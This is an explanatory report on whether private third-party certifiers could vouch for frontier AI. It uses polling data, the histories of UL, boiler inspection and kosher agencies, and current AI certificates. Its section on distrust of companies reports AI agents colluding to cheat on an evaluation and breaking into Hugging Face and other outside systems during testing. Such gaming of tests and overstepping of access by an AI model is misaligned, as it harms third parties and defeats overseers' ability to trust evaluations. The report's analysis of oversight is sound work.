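# Can independent private certifiers vouch for AI when neither AI firms nor governments are trusted?

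## What would a certifier of AI do, and why is one wanted?

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, system or organization meets stated requirements. A third party here is a body that neither makes nor buys the product. Private companies and nonprofits already certify electrical goods, ships and organic food, and some researchers, companies and lawmakers would like them to do the same for artificial intelligence. The idea appeals mostly to people who trust neither AI companies, which profit from a favorable result, nor governments, which may lack the knowledge or independence to judge. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

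### The chain behind a toaster

Certification starts with a standard, a set of written requirements that someone tests or certifies a thing against. For example, the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards organization in Geneva, publishes IEC 60335-2-9 for grills and toasters. Among other things, it covers how hot the outside of a toaster may get, how much current may leak to the casing, and what may happen if the heating element fails to switch off.

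The maker sends samples to a test laboratory, where engineers measure these things. This testing shows only how those samples behaved on that day. A certifier then compares the results with the standard and decides whether the maker may print the certifier's mark on the product. The large certifiers UL Solutions, Intertek and TÜV Rheinland all run their own laboratories. The certifier will usually also audit the factory to see whether the toasters coming off the line match the samples. An audit is a structured check of claims, systems or practices against evidence and stated criteria, so it can cover paperwork and habits that instruments can't measure.

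An accreditor, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States or UKAS in Britain, assesses the certifier. Accreditation is its formal finding that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. The accreditor's assessors examine the laboratory's equipment, staff and records, but do not certify toasters themselves. The relying party is anyone who acts on the certificate, such as a retailer who won't stock an unmarked toaster, an insurer, or a buyer who glances at the label. The maker normally chooses the certifier and pays its fee, an arrangement called the auditee-pays model.

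Many marks involve no third party. The CE mark on a toaster sold in Europe is normally the maker's own declaration that the product meets the law, which makes it a first-party check. A supermarket chain that sends its own engineers to test the toaster before ordering it carries out a second-party check, because as a buyer it has a stake in the result. These labels describe only who does the checking, so a first-party check can be more thorough than a third-party one.

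### Who fills the roles for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international bodies published jointly in 2023, sets out procedures for managing AI in organizations that build or use it. Accredited certifiers check companies against the standard and issue a management-system certificate to those that follow its procedures. The certificate does not imply that a company's product passed a safety test, so a certified company could still sell an unsafe product.

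Nobody has yet agreed on a standard for frontier models like the one for toasters, with a list of properties and limits that a given model either meets or fails. Leading developers write their own safety frameworks and largely measure themselves against those. In place of the testing laboratory, AI has evaluators, outside bodies that test or review a system and report findings without necessarily issuing a certificate. Examples include the research nonprofit METR and the security company Irregular. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI told her that many evaluations leave out basics such as how often a model introduces vulnerabilities into software. Curi also noted that some existing tests grew out of efforts to market new models.

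No organization yet fills the role of certifier for frontier AI. A California bill, SB 813, proposed giving that role to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. There is also no accreditor with the recognized job of deciding which evaluators are fit to judge a frontier model. In September 2026, Curi described a race to decide who would become the accepted third-party evaluators of AI systems. There are already many relying parties, including businesses buying AI services, insurers, regulators and the public. For now they mostly rely on the developer's own account, supplemented by whatever an evaluator could learn with the access the developer granted.

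### What the surveys found

Distrust of both companies and government is common in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In it, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

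Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats and Democratic leaners without confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74% between 2024 and 2026, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency changed hands in that period. Much of this distrust seems to be directed at whoever is in office, which is some argument for a checker that does not change with elections.

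When polls offer independent experts as an option, more people choose them than the government or AI companies. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked Americans who should conduct safety tests and evaluations of AI before its release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. These shares add up to 157%, so respondents could evidently pick more than one answer, and many who chose independent experts also wanted the government or the companies to test.

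Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) points the same way but needs more care, because Fathom campaigns for IVOs. In 2,036 interviews in August and September 2025, it asked how far people trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". Independent experts got 56%, technology companies 50%, federal agencies 42% and elected officials in Washington 35%. Fathom's summary gives the 35% as trust in "the federal government", which makes the gap between experts and government look wider than it would with the figure for agencies. Experts also led technology companies by only six points, even though the survey described them very favorably, as "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest".

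By early 2026 all these figures had risen. Fathom's *AI Governance* puts trust in experts at 71%, technology companies at 61%, federal agencies at 51% and elected officials at 37%. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* dates the fieldwork to January 29 to February 4, so trust in technology companies would have risen eleven points in about five months. That is hard to reconcile with Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), in which the share trusting businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27%. Gallup asked about businesses in general and Fathom about the technology companies developing AI, but the ranking in Fathom's polls is probably more reliable than the percentages.

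Other polls suggest that many Americans still want the government to oversee AI. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June online survey of 1,007 likely voters, found 59% in favour of government safety testing of AI models and 23% against. When asked whether the government or the companies should lead on safety standards and do the evaluating, 62% chose the government and 24% the companies. That question didn't offer an independent tester, so respondents had to choose between the two parties that Pew's respondents doubted. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The most likely explanation is that many Americans want the government to do the job but don't expect it to do it well. That would leave more room for private certifiers that work under public rules than for certifiers that replace those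 rules.

Outside the United States the gap varies a great deal. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). In the United States, Italy, Japan and ten other countries, half or more lacked confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest, while most people in Norway, Singapore, India and China had that confidence. The researchers also asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party came last of eight options, at 74%, compared with 86% for the right to opt out of having one's data used and 82% for clarity about who is accountable when something goes wrong. KPMG is an auditing firm, so it had no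 obvious interest in assurance ranking last.

The surveys suggest that people like the idea of an independent expert better than the institutions they know, but none of them covered an actual certifier with a name, a fee and a record of mistakes.

### Why people doubt the companies

The general reason is money, as participants in Fathom's focus groups said. The events of 2026 added a more specific reason, because they concerned safety testing.

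On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, while the company was evaluating them. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Outsiders who wanted to know more had to wait. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the disclosure, and that the company promised a technical report once its review was complete but gave no date.

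In late August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an outside investigation. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarizes the main findings. Around 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had worked together to cheat on the test, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI had missed several chances to notice, the earliest in late May, nearly two months before the disclosure.

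OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. On July 30 it reported that three of its models had entered or interacted with the systems of three real organizations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also names Irregular as the partner. Two of the three organizations did not know about the incidents until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm, took full responsibility and suspended the evaluations that could reach the public internet.

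*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) covered a fourth case in September, the same month OpenAI identified six more incidents of its own. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

The public learned of these events because both companies searched their logs and chose to publish what they found. To its credit, Anthropic looked for problems that nobody had accused it of. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that such transparency was welcome but "only based on their goodwill". The Anthropic case is also awkward for advocates of outside checking, because the misunderstanding was between Anthropic and a third party.

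### Why people doubt the government

The US government reviews frontier models before release, under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of June 2, 2026. It has not published the framework. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 27 other organizations wrote to the President asking him to release it. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some portions might have to stay secret for national security, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest AI companies could lead to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it should judge. If nobody outside knows what the government tests for, a relying party can't tell what it means for a model to pass.

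The traditional remedy would be an independent agency with published rules, but the Supreme Court has made that harder to count on. *Trump v. Slaughter* arose from the President's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. A 1935 precedent had let Congress protect such commissioners from removal without cause. In September 2025 the Court let her dismissal stand while it considered the case. If a president can remove commissioners at will, and an AI company is in or out of favour with the White House, others have reason to wonder whether a finding about that company reflects the commissioners' judgement or the president's.

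The other decision limits agencies' power to interpret the laws they enforce. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the forty-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide what the law means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still grant agencies discretion in plain words. Congress has been slow to legislate on AI, so an agency that wanted to regulate frontier models might have to rely on an older consumer-protection or product-safety law. It would then have to convince a court that no longer defers to its reading that the statute covers those models.

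Another concern is expertise. Participants in Fathom's focus groups doubted that legislators understood AI, and the White House has come close to agreeing. An official told Curi that the companies know the most about the technology, and she found that the administration would prefer that the industry police itself. Private evaluators draw on the same small pool of specialists as the companies, so some officials and executives consider them too close to the firms they would judge.

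### What a credible certifier needs

Being outside both industry and government, as Irregular was, does not make a body believable. A sensible relying party would want to know four things about a certifier before acting on its announcement that a frontier model is safe to release.

A certifier needs a reason to tell the truth. If its income depends on the goodwill of the developer it judges, it has at least one reason not to, and something else, such as the need to protect its reputation, must outweigh that.

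A certifier must be able to find the truth, which is harder with AI than with a toaster. A laboratory that tests toasters has a settled list of measurements, and a toaster behaves the same way on the bench as in a kitchen. OpenAI had full access to its own systems and still failed for weeks to notice what its agents were doing, so an honest outsider with less access could easily miss it too.

A certifier has more reason to be careful if it faces a penalty for being wrong, such as a lawsuit, the loss of its accreditation, or the loss of customers. Without a penalty, it can save money by being careless, because a careless certificate is cheaper to produce than a careful one.

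Certification also depends on others acting on the verdict. A toaster maker submits to certification largely because shops won't stock the product otherwise. Under a voluntary framework, an AI developer that dislikes a finding can release the model anyway, unless a customer, an insurer or a regulator has already decided to refuse it.

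## How did earlier private certifiers come to be trusted?

Private bodies in the United States began checking electrical goods, steam boilers and kosher food when most buyers could not judge these things themselves and public inspection was weak or missing. All three efforts won wide trust, but it took decades. In each case, some group outside the industry stood to lose badly if the certifiers were wrong.

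### Fire insurers and the electric light

The 1893 world's fair in Chicago had miles of new electrical wiring close to flammable walls of jute and plaster, and fire insurers considered refusing to cover it. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected for an insurers' association in Boston. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories, his inspections were part of the reason the insurers agreed to cover the fair.

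Merrill had already asked his Boston employers to back a system for testing electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they refused. Insurers in Chicago agreed to pay. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* describes a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees and $350 of equipment. On March 24, 1894, Merrill reported on his first product, an asbestos paper that was supposed to be fireproof and nonabsorbent. He found it was fireproof but absorbed moisture.

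Insurers made good backers because they would have to pay for any fire if Merrill passed a dangerous switch. If he failed a safe one, its maker bore most of the loss, so any bias was likely to be towards strictness. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that insurers who founded such laboratories were protecting their own profits as well as American cities.

Merrill incorporated the business as Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, in 1901. Its first standard covered tin-clad fire doors. In 1903 a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, which its owners had advertised as fireproof, killed about 600 people. The staff fought it with extinguishers that were little more than tubes of baking soda. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* presents the disaster as one inspiration for the UL label, which manufacturers have put on certified products since 1906.

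UL backed up its label by sending inspectors into the factories. According to Lytton's *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014), which draws on the historian Scott Knowles's *The Disaster Experts*, Merrill banned gifts from clients, had engineers at the central office supervise the inspectors, and moved inspectors between routes to prevent "unconscious carelessness". By the late 1920s UL had 250 inspectors in 141 American cities and London. The visits continued long afterwards, often four times a year and unannounced, according to *The Market for Safety*. UL was also strict about wording. When a lock maker told its sales force that a product was "UL approved", UL suspended the listing because it does not "approve" products.

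### When the manufacturers started paying

Manufacturers paid part of the cost of UL's testing from early on. In a 1912 speech reprinted in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 49.00*, the president of the insurers' national board said the board had paid for UL's buildings and took no rent or dividends, while manufacturers paid roughly their share of the testing costs. In 1916, or 1917 by UL's account, UL stopped taking the insurers' money and began to rely on manufacturers' fees. Merrill wanted to be free of what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda, and the insurers feared being drawn into lawsuits over UL's work.

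That made UL an auditee-pays certifier, which gave it an obvious temptation to please its clients. Several things countered that temptation. A manufacturer paid the same fee whether its product passed or failed, and about half of the products failed. Councils of outsiders with no commercial interest in the devices, including insurance representatives and government engineers, had to approve the results. Insurers also investigated fires for signs that UL had certified a bad product or set a standard too low. By the early 1920s, UL's inspectors were visiting thousands of factories, so it could afford to lose a client.

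The UL label was officially voluntary, but manufacturers found it increasingly hard to do without. Fire insurers made coverage conditional on UL-approved building materials, and cities wrote UL standards into their building codes. The number of products carrying the label rose from 50 million in 1915 to 500 million in 1922. In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) found that large retailers such as J. C. Penney wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders, and that some insurers charged manufacturers more for liability coverage if they used a laboratory other than UL. Building codes in nearly every state now require smoke alarms certified to a UL standard, according to UL Standards & Engagement.

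Cheit, an independent scholar who generally thought well of UL, studied its standard for woodstoves and found a good deal of guesswork behind the precise numbers. For example, the test for glass doors involved swinging a two-inch steel ball at the glass from an angle that, an engineer told him, "seemed about right". Creosote, a tarry deposit that builds up in chimneys, accounted for about 60% of woodstove fires, yet the standard had no test for it. A UL engineer said UL had no plans to develop one unless the industry asked for it and helped pay. Even so, Cheit judged most of the private standards he studied reasonable, and the exceptions were more often too strict than too lax.

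Asbestos is a worse case. According to UL's history, work by UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools before people understood that inhaling it could kill. UL had tested whether the material would burn, and got that right. An honest, competent certifier can still miss a danger that its standard doesn't cover.

UL's early success also does not guarantee that it has the same incentives today. Lytton reports that in 2012 UL moved its testing and certification into for-profit units to compete with for-profit rivals.

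### Boilers and the insurers' inspectors

Steam boilers gave insurers an even plainer reason to inspect. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company figures published in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881). *The True Harnessing of Steam*, by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded over the following decade and that about 100,000 were in service by 1890. On those figures, at least one boiler in 500 exploded a year on average.

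The states did little about boiler explosions. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called for compulsory inspection and described the existing supervision as so inefficient "as almost to amount to nothing".

Hartford, founded in 1866, sold insurance and inspection together, so it might have to pay for a wrecked factory if its inspector overlooked a cracked plate. Its journal, *The Locomotive*, published counts of the defects its inspectors found (8,746 in one tally from 1890) and a numbered list of explosions around the country. In 1889 the manufacturers' trade association adopted Hartford's standards for building boilers, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

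Inspection could not catch everything, though. In March 1905 an old backup boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a Hartford manager who blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". If he was right, better inspectors would not have helped, and that left controlling how manufacturers built boilers and how hard owners ran them. That required rules for everyone, including owners who bought no insurance.

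Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, despite manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference". The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) gives two accounts of who assembled the five-man board that wrote the rules. *The True Harnessing of Steam* credits ASME, while *Engineering History* credits the state. Either way, Massachusetts had binding rules several years before ASME published its national code.

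Invention & Technology notes that the society president who proposed that code in 1911 also ran a boiler company. The committee included two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, two professors and an insurance engineer, and its chairman had served on the Massachusetts board. This mix brought expertise but also commercial interests, and a later misuse of the code against a competitor led to the Supreme Court case *ASME v. Hydrolevel*.

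Some manufacturers opposed the code. One Philadelphia engineer called it propaganda for state control and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. Others had a practical reason to want it, because each state with a boiler law could demand its own stamp. Brennan quotes an official who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps.

ASME published the first edition of its boiler code in 1915, and the states gave it legal force. In 1919 state boiler inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which its founder described as the "enforcement body" for the code. By 1924 the board had commissioned 338 inspectors, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp. ASME reports that 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province eventually adopted parts of the code by law. South Carolina had no boiler law until 2005.

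### Did the boiler code work?

Boilers are much safer than they were in 1880, but it is hard to say how much the code contributed. The National Board counted 2,087 boiler and pressure-vessel incidents in North America in 1996, down from 2,612 the year before. The count includes any failure caused by faulty equipment, faulty materials or human error, however minor, so it can't be compared with the 170 explosions of 1880.

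Boilers were also improving for other reasons. Steel replaced wrought iron before the code existed, and in the 1930s manufacturers began to X-ray their welds.

Steamboat accidents, which historians can measure against traffic, show that a safety rule may account for only part of a fall in accidents. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) estimated boiler explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers. The rate fell by about 90% between 1825 and 1852, the year Congress passed a serious inspection law, and by a further 72% in 1853. The economists concluded that the law had a dramatic initial effect, on top of a long improvement from better equipment and practice. An earlier law, from 1838, had no such effect. Equipment and practice probably improved in factories too, in which case a simple comparison of accidents before and after the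 code would overstate its effect.

### Kosher food

Kosher certification is the closest precedent for certifying AI, because consumers had good reason to doubt both the sellers and the officials. In his book *Kosher*, law professor Lytton describes price fixing, racketeering and even murder for hire in the early twentieth-century meat trade. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher was not. Trade associations and consumer advocates put the share at 50% to 65%. Kosher meat looks like any other meat, so a butcher could charge the kosher price for non-kosher meat with little fear that customers would notice.

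In Europe, Jewish community councils often had the legal power to license slaughterers and sellers. American communities had no such power, and anyone who disliked a rabbi's ruling could join another synagogue. There were also far too few public inspectors. By the late 1930s, New York City had 18,000 kosher food establishments, while the city employed six full-time kosher inspectors and the state employed ten, which left more than 1,100 establishments for each inspector.

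Private agencies succeeded partly because they certified packaged food, which is easier to supervise than the kosher meat that the city's inspectors had failed to police. Kosher meat needs a trained slaughterer and supervision all the way to the sale, which is expensive and gives sellers a reason to cheat. A factory that makes canned soup or cake mix needs an initial inspection and then periodic visits, and it can spread the cost over hundreds of thousands of packages.

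The largest kosher agency, the Orthodox Union, grew quickly under Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg, who took charge of its certification service in 1950. Until then, companies had typically paid individual rabbis directly. Rosenberg had companies pay the central office, which paid its rabbis a fixed salary whether or not a product passed. He sold certification to food companies as a way to win shelf space in big cities. A manager at Duncan Hines recalled that sales of its cake mix to ordinary shoppers rose 40% in two months. Between 1945 and 1970, the Orthodox Union went from 37 client companies to 475.

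The companies still paid the agencies, so other people had to keep the agencies honest. Lytton gives much of the credit to a small group of consumers. Only about 8% of the 12 million Americans who buy food because it is kosher are religious Jews, but many of that 8% read labels closely. They call an agency's hotline if, for example, a product marked as dairy-free lists milk as an ingredient, and they warn one another. If they lose confidence in an agency, its certification loses much of its value. Their scrutiny also benefits the other 92% of buyers, who don't need to know anything about Jewish law.

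Kosher agencies also have to watch each other. Suppose one certifies a vanilla extract and another certifies the ice cream made with it. If the extract isn't kosher, neither is the ice cream, so the second agency has a strong reason to check the first one's work. Most agencies certify both ingredients and finished foods, so they check other agencies' work and have their own checked. A scandal at one would also damage confidence in the rest. Since 1985 they have had an association where they exchange information and warn each other about certifiers who fall below common standards.

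Religious commitment adds a motive besides money. Many religious Jews believe that eating nonkosher food, even by accident, damages the soul, and that causing another Jew to eat it is a grave sin. An inspector who shares that belief has a reason to be careful when no one is looking. UL's early engineers had a milder version of this motive. They thought of themselves as "anti-combustion missionaries" and accepted lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere.

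The agencies also publish their mistakes. The major ones issue several alerts a month about mislabeled or wrongly certified products, and an industry expert told Lytton that these alerts make consumers trust the agencies more.

The evidence that kosher certification is accurate is decent but not conclusive. By its own figures, the Orthodox Union certifies about half a million products a year, investigates about 500 suspicious uses of its symbol, and takes action in about 50. New York State's figures are more independent. Its inspectors made more than 3,700 visits to industrial kosher plants between 2005 and 2010 and found four violations. The state then cut its budget and dismissed ten of its eleven inspectors. The private agencies have never worked entirely without government, since prosecutors and civil courts still deal with the worst frauds.

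### How AI compares

| | Electrical goods | Boilers | Kosher food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needed the truth | Fire insurers, retailers, city officials | Insurers, factory owners, later state inspectors | Observant Jews, and agencies certifying foods made from other foods |
| Who paid | Insurers and manufacturers, then manufacturers alone | Owners through their insurance; manufacturers later paid to register boilers | Food companies |
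| How errors came to light | Fires, factory inspections | Explosions, routine inspections | Shoppers, rival agencies, published alerts |
| A firm without the mark | Struggled to get insurance, orders or building approval | Risked losing insurance, and later access to states with the code | Lost observant customers and food makers who needed kosher ingredients |

These are success stories, and Lytton chose two of them because they succeeded. He acknowledges that private certification has failed badly elsewhere, including in credit ratings and food safety. The table therefore can't prove that these conditions are enough to make a certifier reliable, but it suggests what to look for.

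AI has a few of these conditions. Several evaluators are competing for a reputation, and some, like METR and Redwood Research, are nonprofits whose staff have a mission beyond earning fees. Companies also build AI products on other companies' models, much as ice cream makers use another company's vanilla extract. If one company builds a medical chatbot on another's model, the chatbot's certifier has good reason to ask who checked the model and how well. Kosher agencies learned to police each other because they depended on each other's work in this way, and AI certifiers might too, once there are enough of them.

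The most important thing AI certification lacks is a party that relies on the verdict, suffers when it is wrong, and can refuse to deal with an uncertified firm. Observant Jews refused to buy uncertified products, rather than merely telling pollsters that they preferred independent experts. Insurers and business customers could do the same for AI, though most don't yet. A small number of them might be enough, judging by the influence of that 8%.

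They would also need a way to notice mistakes. A shopper can read the ingredients on a package, and an insurer can examine the remains of a fire. AI failures can be harder to spot. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's July disclosure, for example, had noticed nothing. Boiler inspectors also had well over a hundred explosions a year to learn from. Nobody should want the most dangerous AI failures to happen that often, but without frequent failures to learn from, a certifier has much less evidence that its tests predict anything.

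The number of clients also matters. UL could fail half the products it tested because thousands of other factories needed its label. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a certifier that offended one of them could lose a large part of its income.

Finally, the earlier certifiers had decades to earn trust. Hartford had been inspecting boilers for almost 50 years when the national code appeared, and insurers funded UL for more than 20 years before it could support itself on fees. Products changed slowly enough in those years that experience with one design helped certifiers assess the next. AI developers now replace their leading models within months, so a certifier that judged one generation well might know little about how to test the next.

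## What do today's AI certificates and audits attest?

Companies that build or sell AI can already buy several kinds of certificate, and some laws require a check. These checks differ mainly in what they examine. A process audit examines how a company runs itself, such as its policies, its records and who signs off on a release. A technology-oriented audit examines the AI system, for example by giving it difficult inputs and scoring the results. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue for doing both, because each gives an incomplete picture. They assume that good processes lead to better systems, but acknowledge that proving it would take long studies across many fields.

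### ISO/IEC 42001

The most widely recognized AI certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001, is based on an audit of an organization's processes. To earn it, the organization has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, decide how to address them, audit itself and correct problems. The organization also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Auditors from a certifier read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. They return every year for a shorter audit and repeat the full one every three years, according to Explore Agentic, an online glossary. The American accreditor ANAB approved its first certifier for this work only in September 2024, according to the auditing firm Sensiba. By March 2026, American, British and Dutch accreditors had accredited BSI, Britain's national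 standards body and a large certifier (BSI, 2026). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers.

Several leading developers hold the certificate. Anthropic (2025) announced its certification in January 2025, calling it "independent validation" that the company had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks. Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance* names the certifier as Schellman, an American auditing firm. StackPosture, a website that tracks vendors' credentials, listed OpenAI as certified in June 2026.

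Microsoft has more than one certificate, each covering different products. According to its compliance documentation, one covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Another covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, and Microsoft names a different certifier, Mastermind, as its issuer. A customer who hears that "Microsoft is certified" would still need to check which products the certificate covers.

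The certificate indicates that, when the auditors visited, the company had procedures for managing AI risk within the stated scope and broadly followed them. This is useful to know, because a company where nobody is responsible for handling incidents should fail the audit. The certificate does not show that the company chose sensible limits, that its models stay within them, or that the company obeys the law. The Estonian standards body EVS notes that the standard does not replace laws or regulations.

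### A valid certificate and a cyberattack

Suppose a company earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the way it develops and releases its AI models. The auditors see that the company's list of risks includes cyberattacks, that it has a written plan for testing each new model, and that a named executive must approve every release. They pick two past releases and find the test results and signatures for both, but they don't run any of the models.

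In June the company finishes a more capable model. Its staff follow the plan and find that the model can discover some weaknesses in software. They add filters to block malicious requests and judge the remaining risk acceptable under the company's own criteria, and the executive signs. In August criminals get around the filters and use the model to break into a hospital's network. The company closes their accounts, records the incident and revises its test plan.

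The certificate was accurate in January and still is in August. The certifier stated that the company's procedures met ISO/IEC 42001, and they did. It made no statement about the June model, which didn't exist when the auditors visited. The standard does not require a model to be incapable of helping with a cyberattack, and it sets no limit on how much help a model may give. The company's response also meets the standard, so the company might pass its next annual audit.

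The certificate would have been wrong if the company had forged the test results or the auditors had never looked at them. If staff had skipped the tests in June to meet a deadline, the January finding could still have been correct, but the certifier would have had grounds to demand changes or suspend the certificate. The hospital could reasonably complain that none of this protected it. It needed somebody to judge whether the model was safe to release, which the certifier had not done.

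Something like this happened in 2026. Anthropic had been certified for about a year and a half when it made its July disclosure. StackPosture's check of OpenAI's certificate is dated June 10, when OpenAI's agents had already shown the first signs of the behavior that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. This doesn't mean either certificate was false. Depending on its scope, a certificate for managing AI products might not even cover a company's internal experiments.

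### UL 3115

UL Solutions, the for-profit descendant of Merrill's laboratory, certifies products that contain AI, such as robots and smart appliances, against UL 3115, which it published in October 2025. UL Solutions (2025) calls UL 3115 an "outline of investigation", a set of safety criteria that the company develops itself for new technologies without an established UL standard. A product that meets the criteria may carry a UL mark.

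UL 3115 comes closer to ordinary product certification, because UL assesses a particular product for a particular use. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* contrasts it with ISO/IEC 42001 on this point. Assessors consider how robust the product is, how it handles data, how people can oversee it and how the maker manages it over its life. Much of that is still paperwork about design and governance, and the company describes the assessment as focusing on "requirements and evidence". UL 3115 is meant for use alongside the ordinary product standards, so a robot vacuum cleaner would still need the usual electrical tests.

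A buyer may conclude from a UL mark that UL found appropriate safety measures for the product's intended use, but can't conclude much about other uses. If a toy contains a chatbot that runs on a frontier model, the toy's mark doesn't cover the same model in a hacking tool. UL notes that many of these products learn, or receive updates wirelessly, after they leave the factory. Unless UL also reviews the updates, a buyer can't tell from the mark how much the software has changed since UL assessed it.

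### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1 deals with change more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private firm that also arranges insurance, wrote it for AI agents that businesses use for tasks such as answering customers or processing invoices. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a support service, the standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Since half the controls are optional, two certified agents may have rather different protections.

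The company decides which of its agents to submit. AIUC's staff then look for gaps and help the company address them, which Schellman says usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC tests the agent, and the company chooses an auditing firm to review its policies and operational controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the auditing firm's role. AIUC writes the standard and accredits the auditing firms, in addition to doing the testing.

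An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months, with new tests every three, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company whose customer-service agent is certified. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of what the quarterly tests must cover. Outside testers must check how well an agent resists producing harmful output, including high-risk advice, bias and deception, and whether it strays outside its task, as a refund agent would if a customer got it to recommend medicines.

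Quarterly testing is better than an annual visit, but a company can replace the model behind its agent overnight, so an agent that passed in January might behave differently in February. A reader may conclude that a particular agent met the requirements and passed its latest round of tests. The result doesn't cover the company's other agents, or the underlying model when someone else builds on it with weaker safeguards.

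The marketing sometimes claims more. When Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certificate in May, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". UL once suspended a lock maker's listing over a milder claim. No set of tests can establish that an agent is safe in every business that might deploy it. The certificate still attracts new customers. In November, BlackLine said it was the first financial operations platform of its kind to earn it (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

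AIUC-1 is now being combined with the SOC 2 examination, which is much better known. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses an organization's controls over its information systems, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and issues a report with an opinion. Business customers often ask for this report before they trust a software company with their data. The accountant might check who can open a customer database and whether former employees have lost access, but those checks wouldn't show whether a stranger can persuade an AI agent to reveal what the database contains.

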